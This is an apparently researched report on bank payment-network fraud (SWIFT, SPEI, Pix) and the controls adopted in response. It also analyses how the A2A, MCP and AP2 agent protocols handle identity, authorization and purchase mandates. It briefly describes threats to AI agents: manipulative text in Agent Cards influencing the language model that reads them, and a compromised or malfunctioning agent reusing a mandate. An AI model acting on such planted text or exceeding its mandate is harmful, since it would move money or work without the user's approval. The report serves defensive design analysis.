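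| Tien Phong Bank, Vietnam, late 2015 (SWIFT) | Possibly an outside provider's | A request in the bank's name for over €1 million | The bank noticed and contacted everyone involved | No loss |
| Far Eastern International Bank, Taiwan, October 2017 (SWIFT) | The bank's | Requests from the bank's own SWIFT system | The bank found malicious software | About $60 million sent, all but about $500,000 recovered |
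| Punjab National Bank, India, 2011–2018 (SWIFT) | The bank's, used by its own staff | Guarantees from the bank's own SWIFT system | Customers objected to a new condition | About $2 billion in false guarantees, recovery unclear |
| Five institutions, Mexico, April–May 2018 (SPEI) | Each institution's connection to SPEI | Transfers of up to 600,000 pesos | Alerts from the victims' own checks and from receiving banks | About 300 million pesos ($15 million) taken, recovery unclear |
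| C&M Software, Brazil, June 2025 (Pix) | The provider's | Payments in the clients' names, some very large and at night | An executive at a receiving bank told BMP | Perhaps 800 million reais ($145 million) taken, at least 160 million recovered |
| Sinqia, Brazil, August 2025 (Pix) | The provider's, through a vendor's login | Business payments in two clients' names | Sinqia noticed the same day and the central bank intervened | 710 million reais ($130 million) sent, about 350 million stopped |
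| Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, France, announced November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | About €100 million, recovery under way |

No published account reports that checking the sender exposed any of these frauds. John Doyle, who held senior posts at SWIFT until 2005, told Reuters that SWIFT "doesn't replace prudent banking practice" and that banks should verify requests themselves. Several victims could have caught the fraud by comparing the messages their systems sent with the payments they had meant to make. Tien Phong Bank did notice the fraud in time, but PNB's accounts did not match its SWIFT messages for years.

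Receiving banks helped expose the fraud in Mexico and at C&M. Unlike the New York Fed and Bangladesh Bank, the senders and receivers in these cases belonged to the same domestic system and worked in similar time zones, so a bank with doubts could reach the other side quickly. When the executive contacted BMP at 4 a.m., BMP could tell immediately that the transfer was fraudulent, so the executive did not need to prove it.

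Brazil's central bank also has more control over payments than SWIFT does. It operates Pix and holds the reserve accounts, so it can stop a payment or disconnect a provider and keep the money where it is. SWIFT can cut off a member's messages, but only banks such as Wells Fargo can stop the payments themselves.

### What banks do not disclose

These cases are not a representative sample, because a theft usually becomes public only when someone sues, a regulator publishes a report or a journalist asks. A lawyer who works on disputes over false transfers told Reuters that they normally end in private settlement or arbitration. Former SWIFT employees said that banks kept quiet for fear of looking vulnerable. Tien Phong Bank first told Reuters that it "did not have any problems", then confirmed the attack two days later. Thefts that were settled privately and attempts that banks stopped without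 telling anyone are therefore probably missing from the record.

The early statements about Mexico were also wrong. The central bank first said that three banks were affected and no money was lost. Within days it raised the count to five banks and the loss to 300 million pesos, while WeLiveSecurity (2018), a news site run by the security company ESET, reported nearly 400 million. Only one bank, Banorte, publicly acknowledged a breach. The newspaper El Financiero put Banorte's loss at about 150 million pesos, half of the official total.

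There may have been earlier warnings. Vanguardia's *Bancos ignoraron 5 hackeos anteriores* reports a claim by Eduardo Espina of the security company Mnemo that thieves had already taken at least $2 million through connections to SPEI from October 2017 onwards, in attacks that went unnoticed at the time. Mnemo sells protection against such attacks, and the claim has no official confirmation. According to the IMF's *Technical Note on Cyber Resilience and Financial Stability* (2022), Mexican prosecutors can investigate only if the institution formally asks them to, and institutions are reluctant to ask because an investigation leads to the confiscation of key equipment, so confirmation may be hard to get.

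The latest large case is still at this early stage. On November 4, 2026, the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa announced that a cyberattack had led to fraudulent operations provisionally totaling about €100 million, and said it was trying to recover the money, according to Boursorama's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa victime d'une cyberattaque qui a permis des "opérations frauduleuses"* (2026). A specialist investigator estimated the total at €118 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa victime d'un piratage de 118 M€*. The money belonged to the bank itself, and the thieves reportedly converted it into cryptocurrency, according to TechRadar's *French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa hit in cyberattack*. It remains unclear how the fraudulent operations entered the payment system, and therefore whether this was another endpoint compromise.

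## What did payment networks change, and did it work?

Payment networks responded to these thefts with common security rules, yearly checks and faster ways to stop a suspicious payment. SWIFT started its Customer Security Programme in mid-2016, a few months after the theft from Bangladesh Bank. The CPMI announced a task force on endpoint security that September and published a strategy for large-payment networks in May 2018. Most SWIFT users now declare that they follow SWIFT's security rules, and by mid-2024 none had reported a false message going out over the network since the start of 2021. It is hard to tell how much the rules contributed to this.

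### The central banks' strategy

The strategy starts from an incentive problem. Banks tend to spend less on security than would be best for all of them together, because their own security budgets do not account for the harm a break-in does to other banks. *Cyber Resilience for digital payments and financial infrastructure in Emerging Markets* (Shirakami, 2021) lists this risk of underinvestment alongside the weakest link and the "collective action problem". A bank that improves its security is still exposed to banks that have not, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

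In June 2016 central banks had already issued guidance on the security of the payment systems themselves, which Shirakami calls the core. The 2018 strategy deals with the participants around it and has seven elements. In October 2019 the CPMI added a toolkit with examples of good practice, some of which Sweet lists:

| Element | Example of a practice |
|---|---|
| Identify and understand the risks | The operator assesses endpoint risks every year, including the risk that participants lose confidence in the system |
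| Establish security requirements | The operator writes requirements for preventing, detecting and reporting fraud into the network's rules |
| Promote adherence | Each participant attests every year that it meets the requirements |
| Provide and use information and tools | Participants block their own outgoing payments above a set amount |
| Respond in time to possible fraud | The operator and participants run emergency hotlines day and night |
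| Support education and information sharing | Participants warn one another of new threats through industry groups |
| Learn, evolve and coordinate | The operator regularly exchanges reports with organizations that track threats |

The CPMI left each country to draw up its own action plan, but warned in *Central banks urge industry wide take-up of strategy to improve wholesale payments* (2018) that flexibility "should not lead to inaction or slow progress". The governors of the major central banks promised to put the strategy into practice at home.

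### The Clearing House's objections

The CPMI had published a draft for comment in September 2017. *TCH Comments on CPMI Proposed Strategy to Address Wholesale Payment Fraud* summarizes three objections from The Clearing House, a company owned by large commercial banks that runs the US payment system CHIPS. The Clearing House disputed that one compromised endpoint might undermine confidence in a whole payment system. It thought parts of the strategy would fundamentally change how payment systems work and who is liable for losses. It also objected that the CPMI was giving operators duties that did not fit their role.

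The Clearing House wanted the guidelines to focus on each participant's ability to secure its own environment, with suitable responsibilities for the sending banks and their supervisors. Operators and others in each country would work out the details under their own law. An operator had good reason to worry that a duty to police its members' security would expose it to liability, because a robbed bank could later argue that the policing was poor.

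The final strategy met some of these objections. It left the details to each country, and its fifth element says that responses to fraud should not affect the finality of settled payments. The 2019 list of practices goes a little further and suggests agreements to avoid "unduly shifting or creating legal liability". But the CPMI kept the two ideas The Clearing House disliked most. The first element still mentions a potential loss of confidence in the system, and the second still says operators should make endpoint security a condition of participation.

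Events so far support The Clearing House's view on confidence. In November 2019, after the thefts in Ecuador, Bangladesh, Taiwan and Mexico, Sweet still described a system-wide blockage as hypothetical. But most of the known victims were small, and a break-in at a bank that handles a large share of a country's payments might turn out differently.

The argument over operators' duties is more evenly balanced. An operator cannot inspect the computers and staff of thousands of banks, but no single bank can impose a standard on the others. In practice, operators such as SWIFT set the rules, and participants report whether they follow them.

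### What the main controls are meant to stop

Minimum security rules make it harder to get into a bank's payment system and send messages from it. The thieves who robbed Banco del Austro used one employee's login. SWIFT has since added two-factor authentication to its Alliance Access software for customers that had none. It requires a second proof of identity besides the password, which makes a stolen password less useful. It would not have stopped the officials at Punjab National Bank, who were using SWIFT from inside the bank.

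Limits on payees, amounts and hours can stop a fraudulent payment even after an attacker has gained access to a bank's systems. Swift (2017), in a reply to the CPMI's draft, announced Payment Controls, a service planned for 2018 that would let a bank screen its outgoing messages by criteria it chose. A rule against paying individuals would have caught most of the 35 orders from Bangladesh Bank, and a rule on business hours would have caught all of them, since the first went out after the bank had closed for the weekend. Limits on amounts work less well against many small transfers, such as those in Mexico.

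Someone still has to choose sensible limits, and a small bank may never do so. One practice on Sweet's list is for the operator to start each participant on the most restrictive settings and let the participant loosen them as its business requires. Another is to concentrate screening on smaller participants and the clients of correspondent banks.

SWIFT also lets each participant choose which other participants it will accept messages from. This blocks unapproved senders but does little against an endpoint compromise, because the false message comes from a bank the receiver has already approved.

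In November 2016 SWIFT introduced Daily Validation Reports, a subscription service that gives a bank an independent record of its messages in case its own records are no longer reliable. On the morning after the theft from Bangladesh Bank, staff could have used such a report to find 35 payments that nobody there had ordered, while most of the money could still be recovered. A daily report helps less on a fast domestic network such as Mexico's, where thieves can withdraw the money within minutes.

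Sweet's list also includes notices of changes to login credentials, which could warn a bank before any money moves. These reports and notices help only if they reach someone independent of the person who sent the payments.

Emergency contacts are meant to prevent the kind of delay that Bangladesh Bank faced for most of a weekend. The CPMI proposes that operators and participants keep contact lists and hotlines for all hours, train staff to block pending payments, and practise in simulated emergencies. This work is growing because some large-payment systems now run around the clock all year, as Shirakami notes.

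A bank that answers the telephone may still hesitate to stop a payment, because its customer could sue if the alarm is false. The CPMI therefore suggests indemnity agreements, in which one party promises to cover another's losses from acting on a request. These might make a bank more willing to hold money. The bank would still have to act quickly and, unlike RCBC in 2016, keep the hold in place.

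Information sharing is meant to warn other banks after one is robbed. SWIFT's contracts require users who suspect a break-in to pass on what they know, and SWIFT circulates the technical details without naming the victim. In 2017 it complained to the CPMI that the law in some countries prevented banks from telling each other about accounts that receive stolen money, and might even prevent a bank from telling another part of its own group.

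### What SWIFT now requires

The 2026 version of SWIFT's Customer Security Controls Framework is now in force. The framework began in April 2017 with 16 mandatory controls, and Deloitte counts 26 mandatory and six advisory controls in the current version. It applies to every SWIFT user and covers the equipment and procedures used to connect to SWIFT, but which controls apply depends on the type of connection. SWIFT revises the controls every year and gives users up to 18 months to prepare for changes.

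Two recent changes extend the rules beyond the SWIFT terminal. The 2024 version made a control on outsourced critical activities mandatory, according to the National Bank of Belgium. This matters for banks that connect through an outside provider, as Tien Phong Bank did. The 2026 version covers connections between a bank's other systems and its SWIFT equipment. BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026* explains that banks must protect new connections right away, while the requirement for older ones will probably come with the 2028 version. Until then, a bank can comply fully and still have weakly protected links on the route its payment instructions take to SWIFT.

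Between July and December each year, every user must declare how far it complies, and a new user must do so before going live. According to Swift's *Submit KYC-Security Attestation*, each declaration must be supported by an independent assessment. The assessor may be external or may work for the bank, for example in risk management or internal audit. About half of the users that had an independent assessment in 2023 chose an internal assessor. Swift can also order a particular user to have an external assessment.

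A bank can ask to see another bank's attestation, but the other bank has to agree. When SWIFT announced the arrangement in 2017, Finextra's *Swift publishes policy guidance for self-administered customer security controls* described access to the attestations of "consenting counterparties". SWIFT expects banks to consider attestations along with money laundering and sanctions risks when deciding whom to do business with. A correspondent bank could, for example, insist on a telephone call before paying out for a client that does not comply. A refusal to share might also be a warning, though a bank may have other reasons to keep its security details private.

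SWIFT may report a user to its supervisor for any of five reasons:

- It has no valid attestation.
- It does not comply with the mandatory controls.
- It has not had an independent assessment.
- It connects through a service provider that does not comply.
- It has not completed an external assessment that SWIFT ordered.

Supervisors can look up these failings in an online application. Giving the right authorities access was hard in some countries because several share responsibility for banks. The National Bank of Belgium reported in 2024 that authorities with access used the data less than expected. So a bank that ignores the rules may face no immediate consequence except a record in the application, which its supervisor may not have read.

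Suspension from the network would be a stronger penalty. In 2017 SWIFT asked the CPMI not to prescribe when operators must suspend a participant. It argued that fixed rules would increase risk, that operators do not always know which participants have weak security, and that the rules could give other banks "a false sense of comfort". Sweet lists limiting a participant's access as a possible response if it fails to fix a weakness. SWIFT's point about what operators can know also applies to its own programme, because a bank that reads a counterparty's attestation from last December knows even less than SWIFT about the state of that counterparty's computers today.

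The central banks that oversee SWIFT long relied on persuasion as well. In 2025 Belgium passed a law that gives the National Bank of Belgium enforceable powers over providers of financial messaging. Vincent Versluys, an IT risk analyst at the bank, wrote in *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report* (2025) that he expected SWIFT to be formally designated under this law in 2026. The powers cover SWIFT's own management and security, so they give the overseers no direct power over a careless bank that uses SWIFT.

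### How many banks comply?

By SWIFT's first deadline, December 31, 2017, 89% of its customers had submitted an attestation. Those customers sent over 99% of the messages on FIN, SWIFT's main messaging service. Euromoney's *Swift customers step up to standards* pointed out that the deadline did not require full compliance. A bank could meet it by declaring that it did not fully comply.

According to the National Bank of Belgium, 86% of SWIFT customers had a valid attestation at the end of 2023, and 84% declared that they met all the mandatory controls. The bank does not make clear whether the 84% refers to all customers or only to those that attested. If it refers only to those that attested, about 72% of all customers declared full compliance. Roughly 1,650 of the network's some 11,800 users had no valid attestation. The share with a valid attestation had barely changed since 2021. It was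 slightly lower than in 2017, but by 2023 SWIFT was asking for more, including the independent assessments introduced in mid-2021.

The results look better when weighted by traffic, with about 99% of messages coming from users whose attestation was supported by an independent assessment. But this figure is of little use for judging the banks most at risk. Thieves repeatedly chose small banks, and hundreds of these could lack such an assessment without lowering the figure much.

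An attestation is also limited evidence about the bank that submits it. It describes the controls at the time of the assessment, and staff may switch one off or stop following it a month later. Assessors have varied in quality, which was one reason SWIFT began certifying them in 2023. A bank can deceive its assessor, much as Punjab National Bank reportedly misled India's central bank.

Even a bank with every control in place may be broken into. An attestation may help a counterparty decide how closely to watch a bank's payments, but it can't show whether the bank intended a particular payment.

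There is less evidence about the CPMI's wider strategy. The committee promised to monitor progress in 2018 and 2019. Its 2019 survey covered, among other things, whether operators required participants to detect attempted fraud and whether operators and participants had procedures for responding to it. Shirakami's presentation, given about two years later, contains no results from that survey and still describes hotlines and tools for blocking payments as "emerging practices".

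### Has fraud fallen?

The best evidence that SWIFT's programme worked is the lack of reported fraud. SWIFT told its overseers that incidents among its customers were declining. According to the National Bank of Belgium's 2024 report, no customer since the beginning of 2021 had reported an incident in which a fraudulent message went out over the network.

That is a marked change from the earlier period, when Risk.net counted at least eight thefts in three years. If thefts had continued at that rate and independently of one another, the chance of three years without one would have been about one in 3,000. The thefts were probably not independent, because the same thieves may have committed several, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

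Underreporting is a more plausible explanation, at least in part. The figure depends on banks reporting to SWIFT and on SWIFT reporting to its overseers. Banks have kept thefts quiet before, and they may still do so for fear of looking vulnerable, even though their contracts require them to inform SWIFT.

If fraud really has fallen, SWIFT's rules are only one possible reason. Some correspondent banks improved their own procedures, as the New York Fed did with its hotline, and thieves may have found easier targets elsewhere. Among SWIFT's measures, compulsory independent assessments cannot have started the period without reported incidents, because they began in mid-2021, when it was already under way, but they may have helped it last. The basic security rules, new software features and daily reports all came early enough that they could have contributed from the start.

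Thefts on domestic networks have continued. The last of the five attacks in Mexico took place on May 8, 2018, the day the CPMI published its strategy, so we can't use those attacks to judge the strategy's effect. The Brazilian thefts came seven years later and exploited weaknesses at providers and their suppliers. They are an imperfect test of the strategy, because it concerns large payments between financial institutions and Pix also serves the general public. But the thieves took money from the reserve accounts that institutions use to pay one another, and Brazil's central bank issued new requirements for providers only after the second attack.

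The Brazilian attacks offer some support for controls that work after a break-in. In the first attack, BMP recovered some of its loss after a warning from another bank. In the second, Sinqia and the central bank acted quickly and stopped much of the money.

The National Bank of Belgium's figure does not cover the period of the theft from Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, and it is not yet clear whether SWIFT carried any of the false payments. If it did, Arkéa's attestation and its assessor's report would show whether Arkéa had claimed to meet the rules. More broadly, SWIFT could use its existing records to check whether users that declared full compliance in the programme's first years later reported fewer thefts than similar users that did not.

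## What do agent protocols check, and what do they leave open?

Agent protocols check who sent a request more closely than whether the sender was allowed to make it. Under A2A, a company's agent has to authenticate every request, but the company decides what an authenticated sender may ask for. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, lets a server identify a program it has never dealt with. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) goes further and gives a merchant signed evidence of what a user approved, but it covers only purchases.

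According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A version 1.0 froze on March 12, 2026. A minor update, version 1.0.1, came out in May. The foundation, which also hosts MCP, says the A2A project joined it on August 17.

An implementation of the A2A specification has to follow a "must" rule, needs a good reason to depart from a "should" rule and can ignore a "may" rule. In the order for bearings, the pump maker's agent is the A2A client, which sends requests, and the supplier's agent is the A2A server, which receives them.

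### Finding the supplier's agent

The supplier must provide an Agent Card, a file that describes its agent's skills, address and login requirements. The pump maker's agent can look for the card at a standard location on the supplier's website, search a catalogue, or use an address configured in advance. A2A does not define the catalogue. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), notes that a company with many agents therefore has to build or buy its own.

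Every card must include the agent's name, description, version, capabilities, skills, and at least one address. A card can be valid without naming the company that runs the agent or listing login requirements. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for programmers, also does not mark these two fields as required.

The supplier may also sign the card. Software can write the same card with different field order or spacing, which would break the signature, so the signer must first put the card into a standard form. The pump maker's agent should verify at least one signature before it trusts a card. To do so, it must obtain the signer's public key, rebuild the standard form and use the key to check the signature against that form. It must not use an expired or revoked key.

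Ghumare notes that signing a card protects its integrity but doesn't establish identity. A valid signature ties the card to a particular key without showing whose key it is. The signature may include an address for fetching the key, but the pump maker still needs a separate reason to believe the address belongs to the supplier. For this, it may keep its own list of known suppliers' keys.

The signature matters most when the card comes from a catalogue or another third party. An agent that fetches the card from the supplier's own website already has some protection, because A2A requires encrypted connections in production and recommends checking the website's certificate. Ghumare cites warnings from the Cloud Security Alliance and Palo Alto Networks that a false card could send a client's work to the wrong place, and that text in a card could influence the language model that reads it. A signature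 helps against manipulative text only if the signer is trustworthy.

All of this protects the pump maker. The supplier will ship goods based on a message, and the pump maker can send one without a card, so the supplier has to use the login to identify who sent it.

### Logging in

A2A has no login system of its own. It treats agents as "standard enterprise applications" and relies on methods that companies already use. The supplier can choose from five:

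- an API key, which is a secret string that the client attaches to its requests
- standard web authentication, such as a password or a bearer token
- OAuth 2.0, in which a login service issues access tokens
- OpenID Connect, which adds a user login to OAuth
- mutual TLS, in which both computers prove that they hold a private key when they connect

The pump maker gets the key, token or certificate outside A2A and uses it for every request. The supplier's agent must authenticate every request against its declared requirements and reject any with missing or invalid credentials.

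A2A accepts authentication methods that differ in strength. One is the API key, which, like a bearer token, works for anyone who has a copy.

The login identifies the client, which may be acting for a user or for another system. An A2A message has no field for the principal, so the supplier learns whom the agent is acting for only if the token or the message text includes this. The pump maker's agent sets the message's "role" field to "user", but every message from a client to a server has this label, whether or not a person was involved.

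AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds identity and discovery tools for agents. Its *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* describes a signed "badge" that gives the supplier more information about an agent, including the agent's definition and the name of the badge's issuer. Any company can verify the badge without having dealt with the agent before, but the company must still decide whether to trust the issuer.

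### Sending the order

A message must have an identifier, a role and at least one part, which can be text, a file, a link or structured data. The pump maker's agent might write, "Please send 40 bearings of the usual type to our main plant by Friday."

The supplier's card might list two skills, checking stock and placing orders, and set stricter login requirements for orders. But the message has no field that names the skill it invokes, so the supplier's agent has to work out from the text which one the pump maker wants. Suppose the supplier has a rule that a certain customer may only check stock. AGNTCY points out that a policy engine, the software that applies such rules, has nothing in the message to compare with the rule. The supplier can enforce the rule only after a language model has interpreted the text, or later, when the agent tries to enter the order in the sales system.

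Some developers have filled this gap themselves. LiteLLM is a program that routes requests to models and agents. Its documentation, *A2A Agent Card*, tells clients to put a skill identifier in the message's metadata, which A2A leaves free for custom data. This works when both parties know the convention, but other companies' agents may not look there.

AGNTCY proposes an extension for the same purpose. The client would declare the skill, actions and resources it expects the request to involve. The declaration could only narrow what the client was already allowed to do, and the receiving agent would still check the work itself, so a client couldn't give itself permission by declaring it. The proposal is still a sketch, and nobody has registered such an extension.

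Two other omissions affect the supplier. Agent Cards have a signature field but messages do not, so the supplier must rely on the login and its own logs as evidence of who sent an order. Agents also may use the message identifier to detect duplicates, but they don't have to. If the connection fails and the pump maker's software resends the order, a supplier that doesn't check for duplicates may ship two crates.

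### Opening a task

The supplier's agent may answer directly or open a task, which is a record of work with its own status and results. An order that takes three days to fill would normally become a task. The supplier's agent must give the task a unique identifier, which the pump maker's agent uses to ask about progress, add instructions or request cancellation.

Under section 7.5 of the specification, once the supplier knows who is asking, it authorizes the request according to the sender's identity and the supplier's own policies. The authorization logic is "implementation-specific". It can, but need not, consider the skills requested, the actions attempted, rules about access to data, and OAuth scopes, which are the permissions attached to a token. Authorizing by skill is awkward because a client has no standard field in which to request one.

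Section 13.1 is stricter and requires the supplier to check authorization on every operation, including a request to view or cancel a task. A list of tasks must contain only those the caller is allowed to see. The check must come before any database search that could reveal the existence of someone else's task. Ghumare concludes that knowing a task's identifier should not be enough to open it.

However, these limits are "defined by each agent's authorization model, not prescribed by the protocol". The supplier may set them by user, role, project, company or something else. If it treats the pump maker as a single caller, any of the pump maker's agents can cancel the manager's order. If it treats each employee separately, a colleague can't follow up on the order while the manager is on holiday. The supplier should document which model it uses.

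A supplier that lets every authenticated customer order anything can therefore comply with both sections, because it must check authorization but chooses the rule for that check.

### Pausing for more authority

Suppose the supplier has run out of bearings and its agent can get them from another warehouse for an extra $900. The supplier's policy is to ask the customer before adding such a charge. Section 7.6 of the specification lets the agent pause in cases like this. To do so, the agent must be working on a task, must set the task's status to "authorization required", and must explain what it needs unless the two sides have agreed on another arrangement.

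The pump maker's agent can then negotiate, refuse, ask the manager or another agent, or supply the authorization itself. A2A does not require a person to make the decision. If the pump maker's agent is carrying out a task for another agent, it may pause that task too and pass the request back. A request can therefore travel along a delegation chain until it reaches someone who can decide.

The specification calls the approved authorization a credential, which the supplier's agent must receive outside the A2A conversation unless the two sides have arranged otherwise. Every agent that passes a credential along a chain can read it, so the specification recommends tying such a credential to the agent that asked for it.

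In A2A, "out of band" means that a credential is delivered outside the protocol's own messages. This differs from out-of-band confirmation because the credential might still come from the same computer that sent the order, over a separate connection. An intruder who controls that computer could then supply both the order and the credential.

After receiving the credential, the supplier's agent may continue without waiting for another message. The pump maker's agent should keep monitoring the task, or it may not notice that work has resumed.

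The released A2A specification does not define what the manager's approval covers. The supplier could read it as permission for this $900 charge, for any extra charge on this order, or for extra charges until the end of the month. If the manager changes their mind an hour later, the pump maker's agent can ask to cancel the whole task, but A2A has no standard message for withdrawing only the approval. The supplier may also be unable to stop the task in time.

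Under Section 7.6.4 of the working draft, as quoted by AGNTCY, A2A does not define the "scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the authorization, meaning what the permission covers, what form it takes, how long it lasts and how someone can withdraw it. The agent's implementation, the issuer of the credential or an extension must define these.

The draft also says that an agent must not treat the pause itself as permission for anything. The agent must not assume that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages on the same task, unless the implementation, the issuer or an extension provides for this. Ghumare describes both as rules of the specification, but according to AGNTCY they are in the working draft, not version 1.0.

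AGNTCY gives an example of what a complete approval might look like. An engineer asks an agent to find out why an online checkout is slow and to fix it if that is safe. A second agent concludes that it needs to restart the payments service. The engineer approves, and the resulting credential allows one action on one named service, works only for this task and expires when the task closes. This process still lacks a standard way to declare the operation, a link between AGNTCY's approval system and A2A's pause, and a format for the credential. AGNTCY has an interest in highlighting gaps that its own tools address, but its account of what A2A omits matches the specification's list of fields.

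### Why the designers stopped there

The specification's stated principles explain much of this. A2A should be simple, reuse existing standards and fit the security practices companies already have. Agents should also be able to work together without revealing their internal plans, tools or memory, which the specification calls "opaque execution".

These are good reasons not to prescribe a login system or a single permission model. A bearing supplier already has customer accounts, credit limits and rules about who may place orders. If A2A required its own versions of these, the supplier would have to run two systems or rebuild its existing one, and many companies would probably not adopt the protocol.

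The reasons for leaving out the skill field are less explicit. The specification describes skills as "largely a descriptive concept", a guide to what an agent is likely to do well rather than a list of commands. A request in ordinary language may also need several skills, and the agent may discover this only while working. A mandatory field would fit such requests badly. An optional one would not, and the designers have left room for it in the metadata.

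The argument for relying on existing practice is weakest for approvals given after a task pauses. A company's permission system can usually record that a customer may place orders, but it may be unable to record that the customer approved one charge on one task for the next hour. If every pair of companies invents its own format for these approvals, agents will have a standard way to request authority but won't understand the answer. AGNTCY makes a similar argument for defining the format once and publicly. An extension could define it without changing A2A itself.

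### How MCP identifies a program it has never met

Suppose the supplier also lets customers' agents query its stock database through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. Unlike an A2A message, a request to an MCP server names the tool to be used, so the supplier can write rules for each tool, but first it has to know which program is calling.

Under OAuth, a program has to identify itself to the supplier's login service before it gets a token. Companies have traditionally set this up in advance, and AGNTCY notes that this requires someone to register each agent with each partner, exchange a secret and manage it. This becomes impractical when thousands of programs may want to connect to thousands of servers.

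Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets out the current alternative, which uses a file called a Client ID Metadata Document. Suppose the pump maker's manager has an account with the supplier and wants to connect the company's agent to it:

1. The pump maker publishes a small file at a secure web address. The file contains the agent's name and a list of return addresses, to which a login service may send the result of a successful login.
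2. The agent asks the supplier's login service for access and gives the file's web address as its identifier.
3. The manager logs in, and the login service fetches the file.
4. The login service must check that the identifier inside the file exactly matches the web address, that the requested return address is on the list, and that the file is complete. It may also check whether the supplier trusts that web domain.
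5. The manager sees the agent's name and approves the access. The login service sends a code to the return address, and the agent exchanges the code for a token.

If the checks succeed, the supplier knows that whoever controls the web address published these details. This is useful if the supplier recognizes the domain, but weaker evidence if it doesn't, because the domain's owner chooses the name that the manager sees. The agent can optionally prove that it holds a private key, though the example in the documentation omits this step. Without that proof, the supplier has less assurance that the program using the identifier is the one the file describes.

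A method proposed for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is meant to let servers trust clients "without pre-coordination while maintaining full control over access policies", according to the protocol's documentation. Much like A2A, it identifies the program and leaves the supplier to set its permissions. Login services and clients should support the method, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) authorization rules, but the underlying standard is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force. MCP has deprecated an older method, in which a program registered itself by submitting its details to the login service, and keeps it only for compatibility. Where two companies have registered an agent in advance, the agent should use that registration first.

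The current revision of MCP, dated July 28, 2026, also tightened the rules for confirming which login service a client is dealing with. When a login response names its issuer, the client must check the name. It must not use credentials from one login service at another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such changes. They apply established OAuth practice to agents that deal with many servers at once, and Tabata observes that none introduces a fundamentally new concept.

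When an agent needs more permission partway through a long task, it should ask again for the permissions it requested earlier along with the new ones. This keeps the agent from losing access it still needs, but it also means the agent's authority tends to grow as the task goes on.

### How AP2 ties an approval to a purchase

AP2, an extension to A2A that Google announced in September 2025, addresses a question that A2A leaves open, which is what the user approved. It does this mainly through mandates, which are signed records of what a user authorized an agent to buy. There are two kinds. According to UCP (the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard for online shopping), the checkout mandate, which goes to the merchant, protects the business, and the payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the payment, protects the funds.

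AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats any agent as "a potential attacker". The user therefore approves mandates on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen whose software must not use a language model. Conventional code must also carry out every check.

Suppose the pump maker's manager wants to buy a tool for $199 and is present to approve the purchase. The merchant sends the agent a signed checkout, which lists the items and the price. The agent prepares both mandates, each containing a hash of the checkout, which is a short string calculated from the checkout's text. Any change to the text would produce a different hash. The manager reads the details on the trusted surface and signs.

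The agent then sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that supplies the card or other means of payment. The provider checks the mandate and, if it passes, issues a payment credential for the purchase. The agent sends this credential and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which checks that the hash matches the checkout it created. If someone raises the price after the manager has signed, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must reject the mandate.

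The access token for the bearings covers orders in general, but the mandate shows approval of this purchase at this price.

AP2 also lets an agent buy when nobody is present. Google's example when it released version 0.2 was buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. The user signs an open mandate, which sets limits but does not name a finished purchase. The *Checkout Mandate* can limit merchants and items, and the *Payment Mandate* can also limit the payee, amount, means of payment and date. The open mandate also contains the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use it.

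When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider receive the open and closed mandates that concern them and check that the purchase is within the limits. In one of AP2's examples, the open mandate allows up to $200 at a single merchant and expires after an hour. The agent signs a $199 purchase 13 seconds after the open mandate is issued.

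These checks prove that the purchase was within the limits, but the user may still not have wanted it. If the manager allows any tool up to $200, the wrong tool for $199 passes. The agent also drafts the limits after working out what the user wants, and AP2 does not cover how it works this out. The manager has to notice any mistake in the draft shown on the trusted surface before signing.

The signature on a mandate may also fail to prove that the user approved it. A verifier can accept the user's own credential, or it can rely on a list of trusted agent providers to vouch for the user's approval. In AP2's example, the open mandate is signed with a key labelled as an agent provider's. An endpoint compromise at such a provider could produce mandates that no user had approved, and merchants that trusted the provider would accept them.

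Version 0.2 of AP2 leaves some details unfinished. An expiry date is optional, although AP2 recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish. The rules define amount limits in whole cents, but one example gives a limit of 100.50, so two programs could read the same limit differently. The specification also does not cover how one shopping agent passes a purchase to another.

### Can an agent use a mandate twice?

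An open mandate to buy one tool for up to $200 should authorize only one purchase. After that purchase, however, the mandate's signature is still valid and a second purchase for $199 would also be within its limits, so preventing a second purchase requires something beyond checking the signature and limits.

AP2 makes the shopping agent responsible for not presenting another open mandate until it has received a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. The stated purpose is to stop an agent from approving several checkouts with the same open mandate. AP2's *Flow Examples* states the rule slightly differently, forbidding the agent to create overlapping mandates until it receives a receipt that reports an error.

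An honest agent will follow this rule, but because only the agent enforces it, the rule gives no protection if the agent malfunctions or is controlled by an intruder. Yet AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A merchant cannot enforce the rule alone because it sees only the purchases made in its own shop.

The credential provider is better placed to catch reuse of an open mandate because it receives the payment mandate before it releases a means of payment. It could record each open mandate and refuse a second use. The closed mandate in AP2's example contains a one-time value, which can help the provider recognize the same signed purchase if it arrives twice. But two different purchases under one open mandate would have different closed mandates, so the provider would have to count uses of the open mandate itself.

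AP2 does require this kind of count when the user has allowed repeat purchases. The user can set a frequency, a maximum number of purchases and a total budget, for example one purchase a month for a year, up to $1,000 in total. To check these limits, the verifier needs a record of earlier purchases, including a running total of the approved amounts for the budget. The rule against presenting another mandate until the previous one is rejected would, read literally, prevent such repeat purchases, so it presumably applies only to single-use mandates.

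The definitions of these limits do not specify which company keeps the total. Credential providers and payment networks both have to check the limits on a payment mandate, so either could keep the total. An open mandate may allow several payment methods. If these came from different providers, each provider would know about only part of the spending unless they shared their records.

The signature alone therefore can't enforce these limits. It protects the $1,000 budget from alteration, but checking whether any of it is left requires a reliable record of earlier purchases. A merchant or credential provider that relies on AP2 should ask who keeps that record.

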